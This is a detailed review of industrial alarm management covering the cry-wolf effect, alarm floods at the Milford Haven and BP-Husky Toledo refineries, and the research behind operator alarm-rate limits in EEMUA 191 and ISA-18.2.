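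Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice false alarms more than misses and may come to regard the whole aid as error-prone. The many interruptions could also have disturbed the tracking task directly. An earlier eye-tracking experiment with simulated drones, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues' *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, had a similar result. According to Dixon and colleagues, frequent false alarms drew participants' eyes towards the instruments and away from their other tasks.

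Other results conflict with this. Schuler describes two experiments with student pilots from *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007). Alerts that gave four false alarms for every miss led to better accuracy and second-task performance than alerts that gave equal numbers of each. But Colcombe's dissertation reports that aids with more false alarms led to worse tracking and less accurate memory. Manzey and colleagues saw no sign that false alarms reduced reliance, although they had not designed their experiments to test this. But they cite later work by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler as evidence that false alarms can affect both compliance and reliance.

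Part of the disagreement may come from differences in how often false alarms occurred. In Dixon and colleagues' experiment, the aid with many false alarms sounded in 80% of normal trials, and each group had only eight students. The experiment shows that very frequent false alarms can make people stop trusting an aid when it is silent, but not that every false alarm does more harm than a miss, since a single miss in a plant can be disastrous.

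Distrust might also spread from one alarm to another. Keller and Rice, in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, had 36 people monitor two gauges, each with its own automated aid, one more reliable than the other. Their data suggest that people do not judge each aid only on its own record. If control room operators behave the same way, one chattering alarm could reduce trust in nearby alarms.

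### Are aids below 70% worse than none?

In 2007 Wickens and Dixon estimated how reliable an aid has to be to help the people using it. According to Schuler, they collected 35 results from 20 studies, compared people who had an aid with people who worked without one, and fitted a line relating the benefit to the aid's reliability. The benefit disappeared at a reliability of about 70%, and below that people did worse with the aid than without it. Reliability accounted for 41% of the variation between results.

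This figure is easy to misapply to alarms because reliability here means the share of all cases that the aid classifies correctly, including those in which it gives no alarm. By that measure, the detector that checks for a 1-in-1,000 fault is 99% reliable, although 91% of its alarms are false, and a broken alarm that never sounds would be 99.9% reliable for the same fault.

Two equally reliable aids can also have different effects. Both imperfect aids in Dixon and colleagues' experiment were 60% reliable. Students did worse with the one that gave many false alarms than with no aid, but the one with many misses made no clear difference to how quickly or accurately they detected failures.

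The US Federal Aviation Administration wanted an accuracy cutoff for software that warns air traffic controllers when aircraft may come too close to each other. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, carried out a meta-analysis of research on automation reliability to find one. They noted that the software's measured accuracy could be very high or very low depending on the analyst's method, so a fixed cutoff means little until everyone agrees on how to measure accuracy.

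Schuler's meta-analysis of 22 studies published between 1996 and 2021 examines what people did rather than how well they performed. For every ten-point rise in positive predictive value (PPV, the percentage of alarms that are correct), the share of alarms that people acted on without checking rose by about seven points, and the share they checked fell by about five. The two shares are equal at a PPV of about 70%, and above that people mostly act on an alarm without checking it. The equivalent point for silence is about 60%.

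Schuler takes this as a sign that people check when they should, because the crossover for alarms is close to the 70% that Wickens and Dixon found. The match may be a coincidence, because the crossover is the share of alarms that are true, while the 70% is the share of all judgements that are correct. Only three of the articles supplied the data on how often people checked alarms.

People can use even a good aid badly. McCarley (2020) gave people an aid that was good at telling signals from noise and also reported how certain it was. They still did poorly, and combined the aid's judgements with their own much less efficiently than pairs of people combined theirs.

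The 70% figure is therefore a reasonable caution that a bad aid can do harm, but not a standard for alarms. An engineer still has to decide how many false alarms to accept to avoid one missed fault. Ugarov et al. (2026), in *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, observe that the only current guidance on where to set a warning's threshold is to assume that people mind false alarms and missed events equally.

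### Alarms with more than two levels

An ordinary alarm is either on or off, even when the system behind it can estimate roughly how likely a fault is. A likelihood alarm shows the operator that estimate, for example by displaying "warning" when a fault is possible and "alarm" when it is probable. A plant alarm's priority does not indicate how likely the alarm is to be true.

Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested a four-level alarm in 1988. According to Schuler, only six students took part, completing about 8,000 trials, and the extra levels helped only when the students' other task was difficult.

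Ragsdale, Lew and colleagues (2012), in *Fault Diagnosis with Multi-State Alarms in a Nuclear Power Control Simulator*, tested 60 students on a simplified nuclear control task. The students regulated water flow and temperature on one screen and diagnosed two possible faults on another. Half of the ordinary alarms were true. In the three-level version, 90% of "alarm" messages and 10% of "warning" messages were true.

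The researchers scored how well students distinguished real faults from false alarms, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score. When deciding which alarms for the first fault to answer, students scored 0.92 with three-level alarms and 0.47 with two-level alarms. That gap was nearly inevitable, because nothing in a two-level alarm indicated whether it was true. The diagnosis scores are more informative, since all students could check indicators before deciding. With three levels instead of two, these scores rose from 0.92 to 0.97 for the first fault and from 0.66 to 0.76 for the second, whose indicators were sometimes misleading.

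However, students tended not to respond to "warning" messages, even though one in ten was real. In one combination of alarm types, students with a three-level alarm for the second fault did no better than chance at deciding which of its alarms to answer.

Other experiments are less encouraging. Colcombe found that three-level alerts did not offset the harm from a threshold low enough to cause many false alarms. In a radar simulation by Fletcher and colleagues, which Schuler also reviews, a likelihood alarm changed where people looked and how readily they reported a target, but did not make them better at telling targets from other objects. Manzey and colleagues, citing Wiczorek and Manzey, say that likelihood alarms improve decisions significantly when people have no other source of information. Control room operators usually have several sources, so they may gain less.

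### Training and telling people the odds

Training seems to help if it teaches people to tell true alarms from false ones. In *An investigation of training strategies to improve alarm reactions*, Bliss and Chancey (2014) had 80 students watch a simulated security screen while doing a word search. Students trained to judge the alarms by patterns of sensor activity reacted faster and more appropriately than those without training. In a second experiment, 56 people practised estimating the time between sensor activity and an alarm, to help them judge whether the alarm was real. Practice with feedback worked no better than simple repetition. People relied instead on what the experimenters had told them about the system's reliability.

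Telling people how reliable an alarm is can help in itself, if they are given the right figure. Schuler describes a 2009 experiment by Wang and others in which people used an imperfect device to tell friendly soldiers from enemies. Those who knew the device's positive predictive value (PPV) relied on it more appropriately. Bagheri and Jamieson, by contrast, told people what share of faults an aid would catch, and their performance did not improve. Someone facing an alarm needs to know how likely it is to be true, and the share of faults caught does not give that probability without the base rate and the false-alarm rate.

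### Operators who can check

Control room operators can usually compare an alarm with other readings. In their other three experiments, Manzey and colleagues gave 200 students the same simulated plant and a way to check any container with certainty. At first a check took about eight seconds, during which the student could not do the arithmetic.

Being able to check alarms almost eliminated the cry-wolf effect. When only 10% or 30% of alarms were true, no student ignored more than 90% of them, and most students checked nearly every one. They made the right decision on 98% and 95% of alarms, respectively. When 70% or 90% of alarms were true, students got only 82% and 87% right, partly because they often acted without checking. But checking took time from the arithmetic. In the groups where half or fewer of the alarms were true, students completed about 61 orders, compared with 75 when they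 had no way to check.

Lengthening the check to 14 seconds made little difference, but with a third task added, students whose alarms were true 10% of the time ignored most of them, and three of the 12 ignored more than 90%. An operator who checks a doubtful alarm on a quiet shift may therefore ignore it on a busy one. Checking would also take longer in a plant. A PPV of 9% means about ten false alarms for each real one. If each check takes two minutes, the operator spends about 20 minutes on false alarms for every fault found.

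In some ways these experiments probably exaggerate how readily operators would ignore an alarm. The students lost the same number of points for a miss as for a false alarm, and nobody would have been hurt. Manzey and colleagues also say that chemical control rooms most commonly require operators to respond to every alarm. But experienced operators do ignore alarms, as they did with the chattering water heater alarm at the Shandong power station.

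In other ways a control room is harder than the laboratory. The students' check was always right, but at Buncefield the gauge that staff would have consulted had stuck. The students also met faults far more often than operators do. Experimenters make faults common because, at a rate of one in 1,000 decisions, most students would never see one in a session of 200. It remains uncertain whether people would keep checking conscientiously through months of false alarms.

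The laboratory alarms were also either true or false, while many nuisance alarms in a plant are accurate but require no action. Human Reliability's *The Psychology Behind Alarm Response* notes that investigators of the explosion at Australia's Longford gas plant found that staff habitually ran the plant beyond its alarm setpoints. Checking the instruments does not solve this problem, because their readings confirm that the alarm is accurate.

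## How alarm floods form and what they did at two refineries

In most of the experiments on unreliable alarms, people received one alarm at a time and had to decide whether to believe it. In a serious plant upset, an operator may receive hundreds of alarms within minutes, many of them true. An alarm flood is a period with more alarms than an operator can handle, commonly defined as more than 10 in 10 minutes.

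### How one fault becomes hundreds of alarms

Pipes connect the parts of a process plant, so a fault in one part soon disturbs others. Suppose a pump moves oil from a drum through a furnace and into a tower, and the pump stops. The operator gets an alarm for the pump and another for low flow in the pipe. The drum fills because nothing is emptying it, and its level triggers an alarm at a high setpoint and another at a second one, usually called high-high. The oil standing in the furnace overheats and sets off a temperature alarm. An automatic trip then cuts off the furnace's fuel, which triggers alarms for the trip, the low fuel flow and the lost flame. The tower no longer receives hot oil, so its temperature, pressure and level all fall past their low alarm setpoints. The stopped pump has produced 11 alarms, enough for a flood if they arrive within ten minutes.

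A rationalisation team could keep each of these alarms, because it reviews them one at a time. A low level in the tower needs a response if it happens by itself. But when the pump has stopped, the operator should start with the pump, and most of the other alarms only make the pump alarm harder to find.

Repeating alarms then multiply the count. During an upset, the automatic controllers and the operators both make corrections, so readings swing and some cross their setpoints repeatedly. If three of the 11 alarms return every 20 seconds, they produce 90 alarms in ten minutes, and the total rises from 11 to 98.

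A plant with few alarms on ordinary days can still have an alarm flood. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board reports in *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) that the console involved in the accident averaged about five alarms an hour in January 2022, which met BP's target. On the day of the fire, it averaged more than 250 an hour. A project that removes everyday nuisance alarms, like the one at Petromidia, may therefore do little to reduce the alarms operators get when something goes wrong.

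### Milford Haven, 1994

On the morning of Sunday 24 July 1994, a severe electrical storm disturbed several units at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. According to HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, lightning started a fire that led to the shutdown of the crude distillation unit, which supplied the site's cracking plant. By the end of the morning, only the cracking plant's catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products, was still running.

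In the cracker, pumps were sending flammable liquid into a vessel whose outlet valve had malfunctioned and closed, although the control system showed it as open. Once the vessel was full, the liquid could escape only through the pressure relief system and into the flare line, which carries unwanted gas to a flame. The flare system could not handle so much liquid, and an outlet pipe failed. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped, reached a source of ignition about 110 metres away and exploded, about five hours after the upset began. The explosion had disabled the flare system, so the safest course was to let the fires burn, and they lasted until Tuesday evening.

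In its full investigation report, published in 1997, HSE counted 2,040 configured alarms, most of them ranked high priority. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, the operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. With so many alarms ranked high, the rankings can't have helped them much in choosing which to answer.

HSE also found that the graphics on the operators' screens lacked the necessary overview of the process. A display comparing liquid flow into and out of the vessel could have revealed the closed outlet, even though the valve's own indicator was wrong.

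### How the upset spread at Toledo

The fire on 20 September 2022 at the BP-Husky refinery, just outside Toledo, Ohio, killed two employees, the brothers Ben and Max Morrissey. It was the last in a series of upsets that had begun almost 24 hours earlier.

The refinery's crude tower separates oil by boiling point. Its lightest liquid product is naphtha, which is highly flammable and collects in an accumulator drum. From there it can go to storage, to a hydrotreater for further processing, or to a gas plant, where it washes sulphur compounds out of gas from another unit. The cleaned gas flows to a mix drum that supplies the refinery's furnaces and boilers, and this drum should contain almost no liquid.

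During maintenance earlier that year, the refinery had replaced the gauge that measured the layer of water at the bottom of the accumulator drum. With the new gauge, water spilled into the naphtha at a reading of 69% instead of 100%, but nobody had told the operators. On the evening of 19 September, an operator partly closed the valve that let the water out. The reading rose to 69% and stayed there. As with the stuck gauge at Buncefield, the unchanging reading was a sign of trouble, but anyone who expected the water to spill at 100% had little reason to worry.

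The water passed into the gas plant and pushed extra liquid towards the hydrotreater, where the pressure rose. A relief valve opened at about 3:20 in the morning, and the night shift closed it. After 7:00 the valve opened again, and so did a second one, which shook its pipe so violently that a drain line broke off at 8:12. Workers sprayed water on the escaping naphtha, which did not ignite, and operators shut down the hydrotreater. The gas plant normally sends its naphtha to the hydrotreater, so they had to bypass the gas plant as well. The bypass left an open path from the gas plant to the mix drum, which affected what happened that evening.

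The alarm flood started at about 7:00 a.m. From then until after the fire, the console received at least 10 alarms in all but two ten-minute periods.

With the hydrotreater and gas plant unavailable, naphtha could go only to storage, and the valve on that line could not pass enough of it while the crude tower was unstable. The tower exceeded its pressure limits 11 times during the day shift. One high-pressure alarm stayed active for about eight hours. Between 3:00 and 4:00 p.m., managers and engineers discussed shutting the tower down or putting it on circulation, which means recycling the oil already in it without adding more. They decided to do neither for the time being. One of them wrote an email summarising the meeting but never sent it, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found no evidence that anybody told the night shift's coordinator or console operators what the meeting had agreed.

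### The last two hours

The console normally had one operator, but that night it had two. One had worked alone in the control room for less than a month, and the other, who had six years' experience, had come in to help. Soon after they took over, one of them decided that too much light crude oil was entering the tower, since it produced naphtha that had nowhere to go. The operator removed all the light crude, about a third of the feed, within 14 minutes, and the sudden change upset the tower again.

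| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 4:56 to 5:10 | An operator removes all light crude from the feed |
| 5:30 | Temperatures in the crude tower begin to rise rapidly |
| 5:40 | The level in the accumulator drum reaches 89%, up from 47% five minutes earlier |
| 5:41 | An operator opens the valve that sends naphtha to the gas plant |
| 6:09 | Naphtha begins to overflow from the gas plant into the mix drum |
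| 6:10 | The mix drum's high-level alarm goes off |
| 6:13 | The crude tower loses the last of its three cooling flows |
| 6:17 | An operator radios the outside crew to check the mix drum |
| 6:20 | Black smoke from a furnace indicates that naphtha has reached it |
| 6:27 | The refinery coordinator orders a shutdown |
| 6:39 | A gas detector near the mix drum shows enough vapour to burn |
| 6:46 | The vapour ignites |
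| 7:04 | An operator closes the valve to the gas plant |

The operators used the idle gas plant as spare storage for naphtha because an overfull accumulator drum could have sent liquid into a compressor and shut down another unit. Without their knowledge, the day shift had closed the outlet at the bottom of the gas plant's main tower, so the tower filled faster than they could have expected. The naphtha then flowed through the open bypass into the mix drum.

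When the outside crew reported that the liquid was above the top of the mix drum's sight glass, the control room told them to "just drain it as fast as you guys can". The crew opened lines to the flare system and the sewer, but liquid kept overflowing towards the furnaces. Two of them left to check other equipment. The Morrissey brothers stayed and opened more valves, including one that released naphtha straight onto the ground. Other members of the crew thought the liquid was a mixture of water and amine, a chemical used to clean gas, and the brothers may have thought so too.

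Between the start of the night shift and the fire, the console received 24 to 281 alarms in each ten-minute period. The total from 6:50 a.m. to 6:49 p.m. was 3,712.

### How operators failed during the floods

The clearest delay at Toledo was the seven minutes between the mix drum's alarm and the radio call. The alarm was colour-coded as high priority, but 55 alarms reached the console in that time, while the crude tower was losing its cooling. One operator told investigators about "feeling very overwhelmed" as the alarms came in. Naphtha reached the first furnace only about ten minutes after the mix drum's alarm, so the delay took up most of the time available.

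A faster call might not have prevented the overflow. Naphtha was entering the gas plant at more than 18,700 barrels a day, and BP estimated that the line from the mix drum to the flare system could drain about 9,800. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that operators would have had to limit or stop the flow of naphtha to prevent the overflow. They could have done that from the console by closing the valve they had opened at 5:41, and even at 6:17 they probably still had time to keep some of the naphtha out of the furnaces. They responded late, but the bigger problem was that they did not know where the liquid was coming from.

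From 5:30 to 6:45 the console received 765 alarms from 203 sources, and six of those sources accounted for 47.2% of the total. The most frequent alarm was for high flow from the gas plant to the mix drum, through a pipe that normally carried only gas. This alarm pointed directly to the source of the liquid. At 6:30 it went off 22 times in one minute, but investigators found no evidence that anybody in the control room acted on it.

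By 6:30 naphtha had already reached the furnaces and the mix drum was full, but the brothers had not yet opened the valves to the ground. Closing the valve to the gas plant then might still have reduced the release.

Engineers usually look for nuisance alarms by ranking alarms by frequency. That method would have put this alarm, the most useful of the evening, at the top of the list of "bad actors". It did need fixing, because an alarm that returns every 2.7 seconds is hard to distinguish from noise. But removing it would have been a serious mistake. The right fix was to make it annunciate once and stay on, perhaps with a wider deadband.

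The operators seem to have focused mostly on the crude tower and its accumulator drum. They had opened the valve to lower the drum's level, and the level fell, so the action appeared to have worked. Its harmful effect appeared half an hour later in equipment they thought of as out of service. This behavior fits well with Moray and Rotenberg's finding that people prefer to finish with one fault before starting on another. One operator told investigators that he had seen the evening's events as a "normal upset" that the team could handle.

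Operators in a flood may also silence alarms without reading them. At Milford Haven they had 2.4 seconds for each alarm, and at Toledo's peak they had 2.1. That is about long enough to press the acknowledge button, but not to read the line, find the right screen and decide what to do. According to EEMUA guidance cited by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, operators will very likely stop using the alarm system at much lower alarm rates than these. It is difficult to establish afterwards how often operators silence alarms unread, because an alarm log can record when someone acknowledged an alarm but not whether they understood it.

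At Toledo, one operator also shelved the gas plant tower's two high-level alarms after they went off as the tower filled with naphtha. Shelving temporarily suppresses an alarm and removes it from the active list, and at this refinery it could last up to 12 hours. The decision was understandable, since the operators were filling the tower on purpose and already knew that its level was rising. But those alarms were also the main reminder that the tower was filling up, and when the mix drum's alarm went off, the active list no longer showed the two problems together.

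### How much the floods contributed

An alarm flood that precedes an accident did not necessarily cause it. A plant in serious trouble will produce many alarms even if its operators are coping well, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board treats the high alarm rate at Toledo as partly a sign of the upset.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board attributes the fire to the opening of valves and removal of a flange on the mix drum, which released naphtha to the ground. Its chairperson, Steve Owens, said that "nearly everything that could go wrong did go wrong during this incident" (U.S. Chemical Safety Board, 2024). The Board lists five contributing factors: the alarm flood, a lack of effective safeguards against overflow, the failure to shut the crude tower down or put it on circulation, poor policies for abnormal situations, and the failure to learn from earlier incidents.

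Investigators attributed delays and errors in answering critical alarms to the flood, along with problems in communication between shifts. They concluded more cautiously that, with fewer alarms, the night operators "might have identified" the source of the liquid and stopped it. The operators' accounts and the unanswered flow alarm make this plausible.

Several other failures would have remained even without the alarm flood. The refinery had no procedure for a high level in the mix drum, so operators had to improvise. One of the drum's two level gauges levelled off at about 67% when the drum was full, because technicians had calibrated it for a denser liquid. When the crew opened a drain next to that gauge, its reading fell to zero, as if the drum were empty. The gas detector near the drum sounded a local horn, but a configuration error had disabled its alarm in the control room. The flood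 also does not easily explain why managers decided in the afternoon to keep the crude tower running, or why nobody sent the email.

During an earlier upset, in 2019, operators at the same refinery opened the same valve, and naphtha overflowed by the same route into the mix drum. They cut back the flow before any naphtha reached the furnaces. This shows that operators could find the source in time, but the outlet at the bottom of the gas plant's tower was open in 2019, which probably gave them longer to do it. The refinery's investigation of that incident led to no action to prevent another overflow.

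Better settings would have helped with the flood, but would not have ended it. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concludes that if the refinery had made fuller use of deadbands and delay timers, the flood would have been more manageable and operators could have prevented or stopped the flow of naphtha into the mix drum. The alarm counts allow a rough check on this:

| 5:30 to 6:45 p.m. | Alarms | Average per ten minutes |
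|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 765 | 102 |
| Without the six most frequent sources | 404 | 54 |
| One alarm from each of the 203 sources | 203 | 27 |

If each source had produced at most one alarm, the operators would have received 203 alarms instead of 765, and the flow alarm from the gas plant would have been easier to notice. They would still have received 27 alarms every ten minutes, nearly three times the usual threshold for a flood, because removing repeats does not stop an upset from spreading from one piece of equipment to the next.

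An automatic safeguard would have been more dependable. When designing the gas plant, engineers had considered a control that would close the naphtha valve if the level in the plant's tower was too high, but the refinery never installed it. The refinery relied on operators to respond to high-level alarms on the tower and the mix drum. Both alarms could warn of the same overflow, but they depended on the same people at the same console. An alarm flood can defeat all such safeguards at once, just when they are needed. A company that counts each alarm as a separate layer of protection will therefore overestimate its protection.

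At Milford Haven, HSE blamed the explosion on a combination of failures in management, equipment and control systems. It found that the excessive number of alarms made the operators' response less effective. It also found that maintenance had been inadequate, that the company had modified the plant without assessing the consequences, and that staff had tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. Even with few alarms, the operators' screen would still have shown the closed valve as open, but the flood made them less likely to notice that the rising level contradicted the display.

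In both accidents, shutting down earlier would probably have helped more than any change to the alarms, because it would have removed the source of the upset as well as many of the alarms. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board recommended that the Toledo refinery give its employees clear authority to stop unsafe work, especially during alarm floods. An operator could then treat a flood as a reason to stop the process, even without knowing what is wrong.

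The refinery's new owner, Ohio Refining Company, has since changed the alarm system, installed an automatic drain from the mix drum to the flare system, and blocked the route to the sewer in normal operation. According to a follow-up by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the company now analyses alarm floods daily as well as monthly, and reviews every case in which a console exceeds a set number of alarms in ten minutes. The Board also asked ISA to add targets for individual floods to its standard, because a monthly average can obscure a disastrous flood during a single shift.

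## How many alarms an operator can handle

An alarm flood is usually defined as more than ten alarms in ten minutes. Like most numerical limits in the guidance, this threshold comes from the judgement of experienced people. Two experiments at Louisiana State University (LSU) later measured how people perform at different alarm rates. In the second, professional operators with no other tasks kept up with well over ten alarms in ten minutes.

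### The published limits

The limits are per operator, and they differ between normal running and the minutes after an upset. David Strobhar and Craig Harvey, who both worked on the LSU research, give EEMUA's 1999 figures for normal running in their *Chemical Processing* article, *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* Stauffer gives the ISA-18.2 figures in *Make some Alarming Moves*.

| | EEMUA 191 | ISA-18.2 |
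|---|---|---|
| Normal running, average alarms per ten minutes | Under 1 is the goal, 2 is manageable, 5 is probably too many | 1 is very likely acceptable, 2 is the most an operator can manage |
| After an upset, alarms in ten minutes | Under 10 is manageable, 20 to 100 is hard to cope with, over 100 is definitely excessive | No separate limit, but no more than 10 in any ten minutes and floods for less than about 1% of the time |

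The Abnormal Situation Management (ASM) Consortium, an industry research group, makes a stronger claim in guidelines quoted by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB): people can "analyze and react only to a maximum of about 10 alarms" in any ten minutes, and the risk in the plant rises dramatically above this rate. The consortium also calls for assessing the alarms' impact whenever the peak exceeds 50 in ten minutes.

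The limits are much higher after an upset than during normal running because the operator's job changes. On an ordinary shift, the limit has to leave time for the other work that alarms interrupt, but during an upset, answering alarms may be most of the job.

### Where the numbers came from

Strobhar, a human factors engineer, said in Automation World's *Consortium Reports New Findings on Alarm Rates* (2010) that EEMUA's targets were generally based on consensus estimates and that ISA-18.2 essentially reused them. VanCamp, a member of the ISA committee, similarly writes in *Alarm Management By the Numbers* (2016) that the targets rest largely on the practical experience of the companies on the committees and that more human factors research is needed to validate them. VanCamp managed the marketing of Emerson's alarm products, which help plants meet the targets, so he had little reason to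 play the targets down.

The magazine Chemical Engineering reasons that, during normal running, an operator can generally work through all the steps of answering an alarm once every ten minutes without neglecting other duties, which gives a limit of about 150 alarms a day. But if each alarm takes ten minutes, as the IChemE Safety Centre estimates, an operator who dealt with them one at a time would have no time left for anything else. The limit works only if the operator can do other jobs while waiting for the process to respond, or if most alarms take much less than ten minutes.

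Less evidence supports the ASM Consortium's maximum of ten alarms. The CSB repeats the claim without citing an experiment, and the agreement between EEMUA, ISA and the consortium adds little support if they all drew on the same estimates.

Surveys can show whether the limits are achievable. Chemical Processing reports an ASM study of 37 consoles in normal operation, with an average of 2.3 alarms per ten minutes and a median of 1.77. More than half of the consoles were therefore within the limit of two, and a few busy ones pulled up the average. An HSE survey found an average of five, which EEMUA considers probably too many. The article also gives a monthly peak of 31 to 50 alarms in ten minutes for 95% of consoles, although it is unclear which survey this comes from. If it is typical, plants that do well in normal operation still regularly exceed the limit for an upset. None of these figures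 measures how well the operators coped.

### Students on a simulated pipeline

The LSU experiments were meant to replace the estimates with measurements. The Center for Operator Performance, a consortium whose members include oil companies and control system suppliers, paid for them.

The first study, *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards for liquid pipeline control room* (Uhack, 2010), tested 39 volunteers on a realistic simulation of a liquid pipeline. They were engineering and construction management students who had learned to use the simulator. Each completed ten scenarios, each ten minutes long with 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 alarms. The screen listed alarms in order of time in five scenarios and grouped them by priority in the other five. Uhack measured how long the students took to acknowledge each alarm and to begin a corrective action, and whether the action was right.

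The students' performance was almost the same at 1, 2, 5 and 10 alarms but much worse at 20. Grouping the alarms by priority reduced this decline. Strobhar reported that performance at 20 alarms was about 40% higher with the grouped list than with a chronological one. The students used the grouping to answer high-priority alarms sooner, which worsened their response to low-priority ones.

Since Uhack tested nothing between 10 and 20, the students' limit could lie anywhere in that range. The scenarios were also short. People can keep up a pace for ten minutes that would exhaust them over a shift, and a small backlog has no time to grow.

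EEMUA considers a long-term average of ten alarms every ten minutes in normal running "very likely to be unacceptable". At that rate an operator would receive 1,440 alarms a day while also running the plant. Automation World suggests that the laboratory result contradicts EEMUA, but managing that rate for ten minutes in a laboratory does not conflict with a judgement about the long-term average.

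### Professionals at higher rates

The second experiment, reported in *Performance of control room operators in alarm management* (Buddaraju, 2011), tested 25 professional pipeline and refinery operators at 15, 20, 25 and 30 alarms per ten minutes. Each scenario lasted an hour. The mix of priorities followed the guidance, with only 5% high, whereas the students had received equal numbers of high, medium and low.

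The operators averaged 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest alarm rate and almost 26 at the highest. They kept their response times for high- and medium-priority alarms about equal by spending less time on low-priority alarms. Buddaraju found a significant difference in response time between 25 and 30 alarms per ten minutes, and Chemical Processing reports that a queue began to form at 30.

Rate was not the only thing that changed between scenarios. According to a 2011 conference paper of the same title, each operator ran six, which covered only six of the eight possible combinations of rate and display:

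| Alarms per ten minutes | Listed by time | Grouped by priority |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | Tested | Not tested |
| 20 | Tested | Tested |
| 25 | Tested | Tested |
| 30 | Not tested | Tested |

Operators used different displays at 15 and 30 alarms, so it is unclear how much of the rise in response time from 19 to 26 seconds is due to the alarm rate. The display probably did not cause the rise, because operators had the grouped list at 30 alarms, and average response times were slightly, though not significantly, better with that list. The slowdown might have been a little larger if the display had stayed the same. The rates of 20 and 25 do not have this problem, since operators faced both rates with each display.

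The small benefit from grouping in this experiment may reflect the mix of priorities. At 30 alarms per ten minutes, the professionals received an average of 1.5 high-priority alarms. The students had received more than three at a rate of 10 and nearly seven at 20, so they had more to gain from a list that separated the urgent ones. In a later LSU study, *Effect of different alarm interfaces on controller response*, Datta (2014) tested 31 people with three displays at 10 and 20 alarms. The display again made a difference, with significant effects on both speed and accuracy, and a revised version of the grouped list did best.

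The professionals also repeated part of the students' test. At 10 alarms in 10 minutes the two groups performed about equally, but at 20 alarms the professionals were about twice as fast. A company that judges a new operator on quiet shifts may therefore learn little about how that person will cope with an upset.

### When a backlog starts

The times from the second experiment allow a simple calculation. An operator has 600 seconds in ten minutes, and the work needed is the number of alarms multiplied by the time each one takes:

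15 alarms × 19 seconds = 285 seconds

30 alarms × 26 seconds = 780 seconds

An operator who receives 15 alarms every ten minutes is busy for a little less than half the time. At 30 alarms every ten minutes, the operator falls three minutes further behind in each ten-minute period. After an hour, the backlog is 18 minutes of work, or about 41 unanswered alarms.

The backlog starts somewhere between 15 and 30 alarms per ten minutes. If the time per alarm rises steadily from 19 to 26 seconds over that range, 25 alarms take about 592 seconds, almost the whole ten minutes. This fits the significant slowdown that Buddaraju found between 25 and 30 alarms.

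The calculation assumes that operators spend the full 19 or 26 seconds working on an alarm. If timing started when the alarm appeared, those times include some waiting. An average of 26 seconds at 30 alarms would then mean that 1.3 alarms were open at any moment, which need not lead to a growing backlog. A queue did form at that rate, so the operators were probably close to their limit, but 41 alarms is only a rough estimate.

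The averages also hide bursts. If 15 alarms arrive at once, the operator needs 14 × 19 = 266 seconds to deal with the first 14, so the last alarm waits more than four minutes. If the same 15 alarms were spread evenly over ten minutes, they would hardly wait.

Above all, the operators in the experiment had no other tasks. Strobhar and Harvey excluded monitoring, control, administration and communication to find the upper limit for someone who only answers alarms. If radio calls and process adjustments take up half of an operator's time, 300 seconds of every ten minutes remain, which is enough for 15 alarms at 19 seconds each. If other work takes up two-thirds of the time, the operator can handle ten alarms, which is the limit in the guidance.

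### Is the limit of ten too cautious?

Strobhar and Harvey call the EEMUA and ISA targets "conservative", meaning that operators at a plant that meets them should be able to manage their alarms. In *How to Build a Better Operator* (Hand, 2012), Strobhar described ten alarms in ten minutes as very conservative, thought that 20 to 25 might be workable with good operators and displays, and said that many companies were "beating themselves over their heads" to reach ten. A consortium of companies that would benefit from a looser limit paid for the research, although that does not make the measurements wrong.

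In a journal article on the student experiment, Harvey, Uhack and Bégat (2015) make a more cautious recommendation of no more than one alarm per minute, with a display grouped by priority. That rate equals ten alarms in ten minutes, the limit that Strobhar considers very conservative. It was the highest rate at which the researchers saw no decline, but they did not test 12 or 15 alarms in ten minutes, so the student data do not rule out a higher limit.

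Experienced people answered 20 alarms every ten minutes for an hour without falling behind, so the ASM Consortium's maximum of ten is too low as a measure of human ability. It is much easier to defend as a limit for a working control room, where operators have other things to do.

The laboratory work was probably easier, too. The students' times ran only until they began a corrective action, and Buddaraju used the same kind of measure. An operator in a plant also has to check that the action worked, and the cause may lie in another unit, as it did at Toledo. This extra work would explain part of the gap between 19 seconds per alarm in the simulator and the ten minutes that the IChemE Safety Centre assumes. If some alarms in an upset take several minutes to diagnose, even ten alarms in ten minutes could be too many. For example, if three alarms need three minutes each and the other seven need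 19 seconds each, the operator needs 673 seconds but has only 600.

An engineer could therefore treat ten as a reasonable planning figure and measure how long operators take to handle the plant's own alarms. VanCamp similarly advises sites to survey their operators and study their own upsets before setting targets.

### What the usual metrics measure

Alarm software can calculate most of the standard metrics from the DCS event log. VanCamp gives a typical table for a plant's performance report. The targets largely follow the published guidance, while companies commonly set the action limits themselves:

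| Metric | Target | Action limit |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per operator per hour | Under 12 | Over 18 |
| Ten-minute periods with more than 10 alarms | Under 1% | Over 5% |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | Over 10 |
| Share of alarms from the ten most frequent sources | Under 1% to about 5% | Over 20% |
| Chattering and fleeting alarms | 0 | Over 5 |
| Alarms active for more than 24 hours | Under 5 on any day | Over 5 |

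The second and third targets are slightly inconsistent, because a plant with more than ten alarms in 0.5% of its ten-minute periods meets the second but misses the third.

An average alarm rate can hide floods. VanCamp describes a system that averaged 16.5 alarms an hour, just under the action limit. It produced 100.7 an hour during floods and 7.9 an hour the rest of the time. These figures imply that the system was in flood about 9% of the time and that more than half of all its alarms occurred then. An engineer who saw only the average might look for nuisance alarms in normal operation, where the system already met the target.

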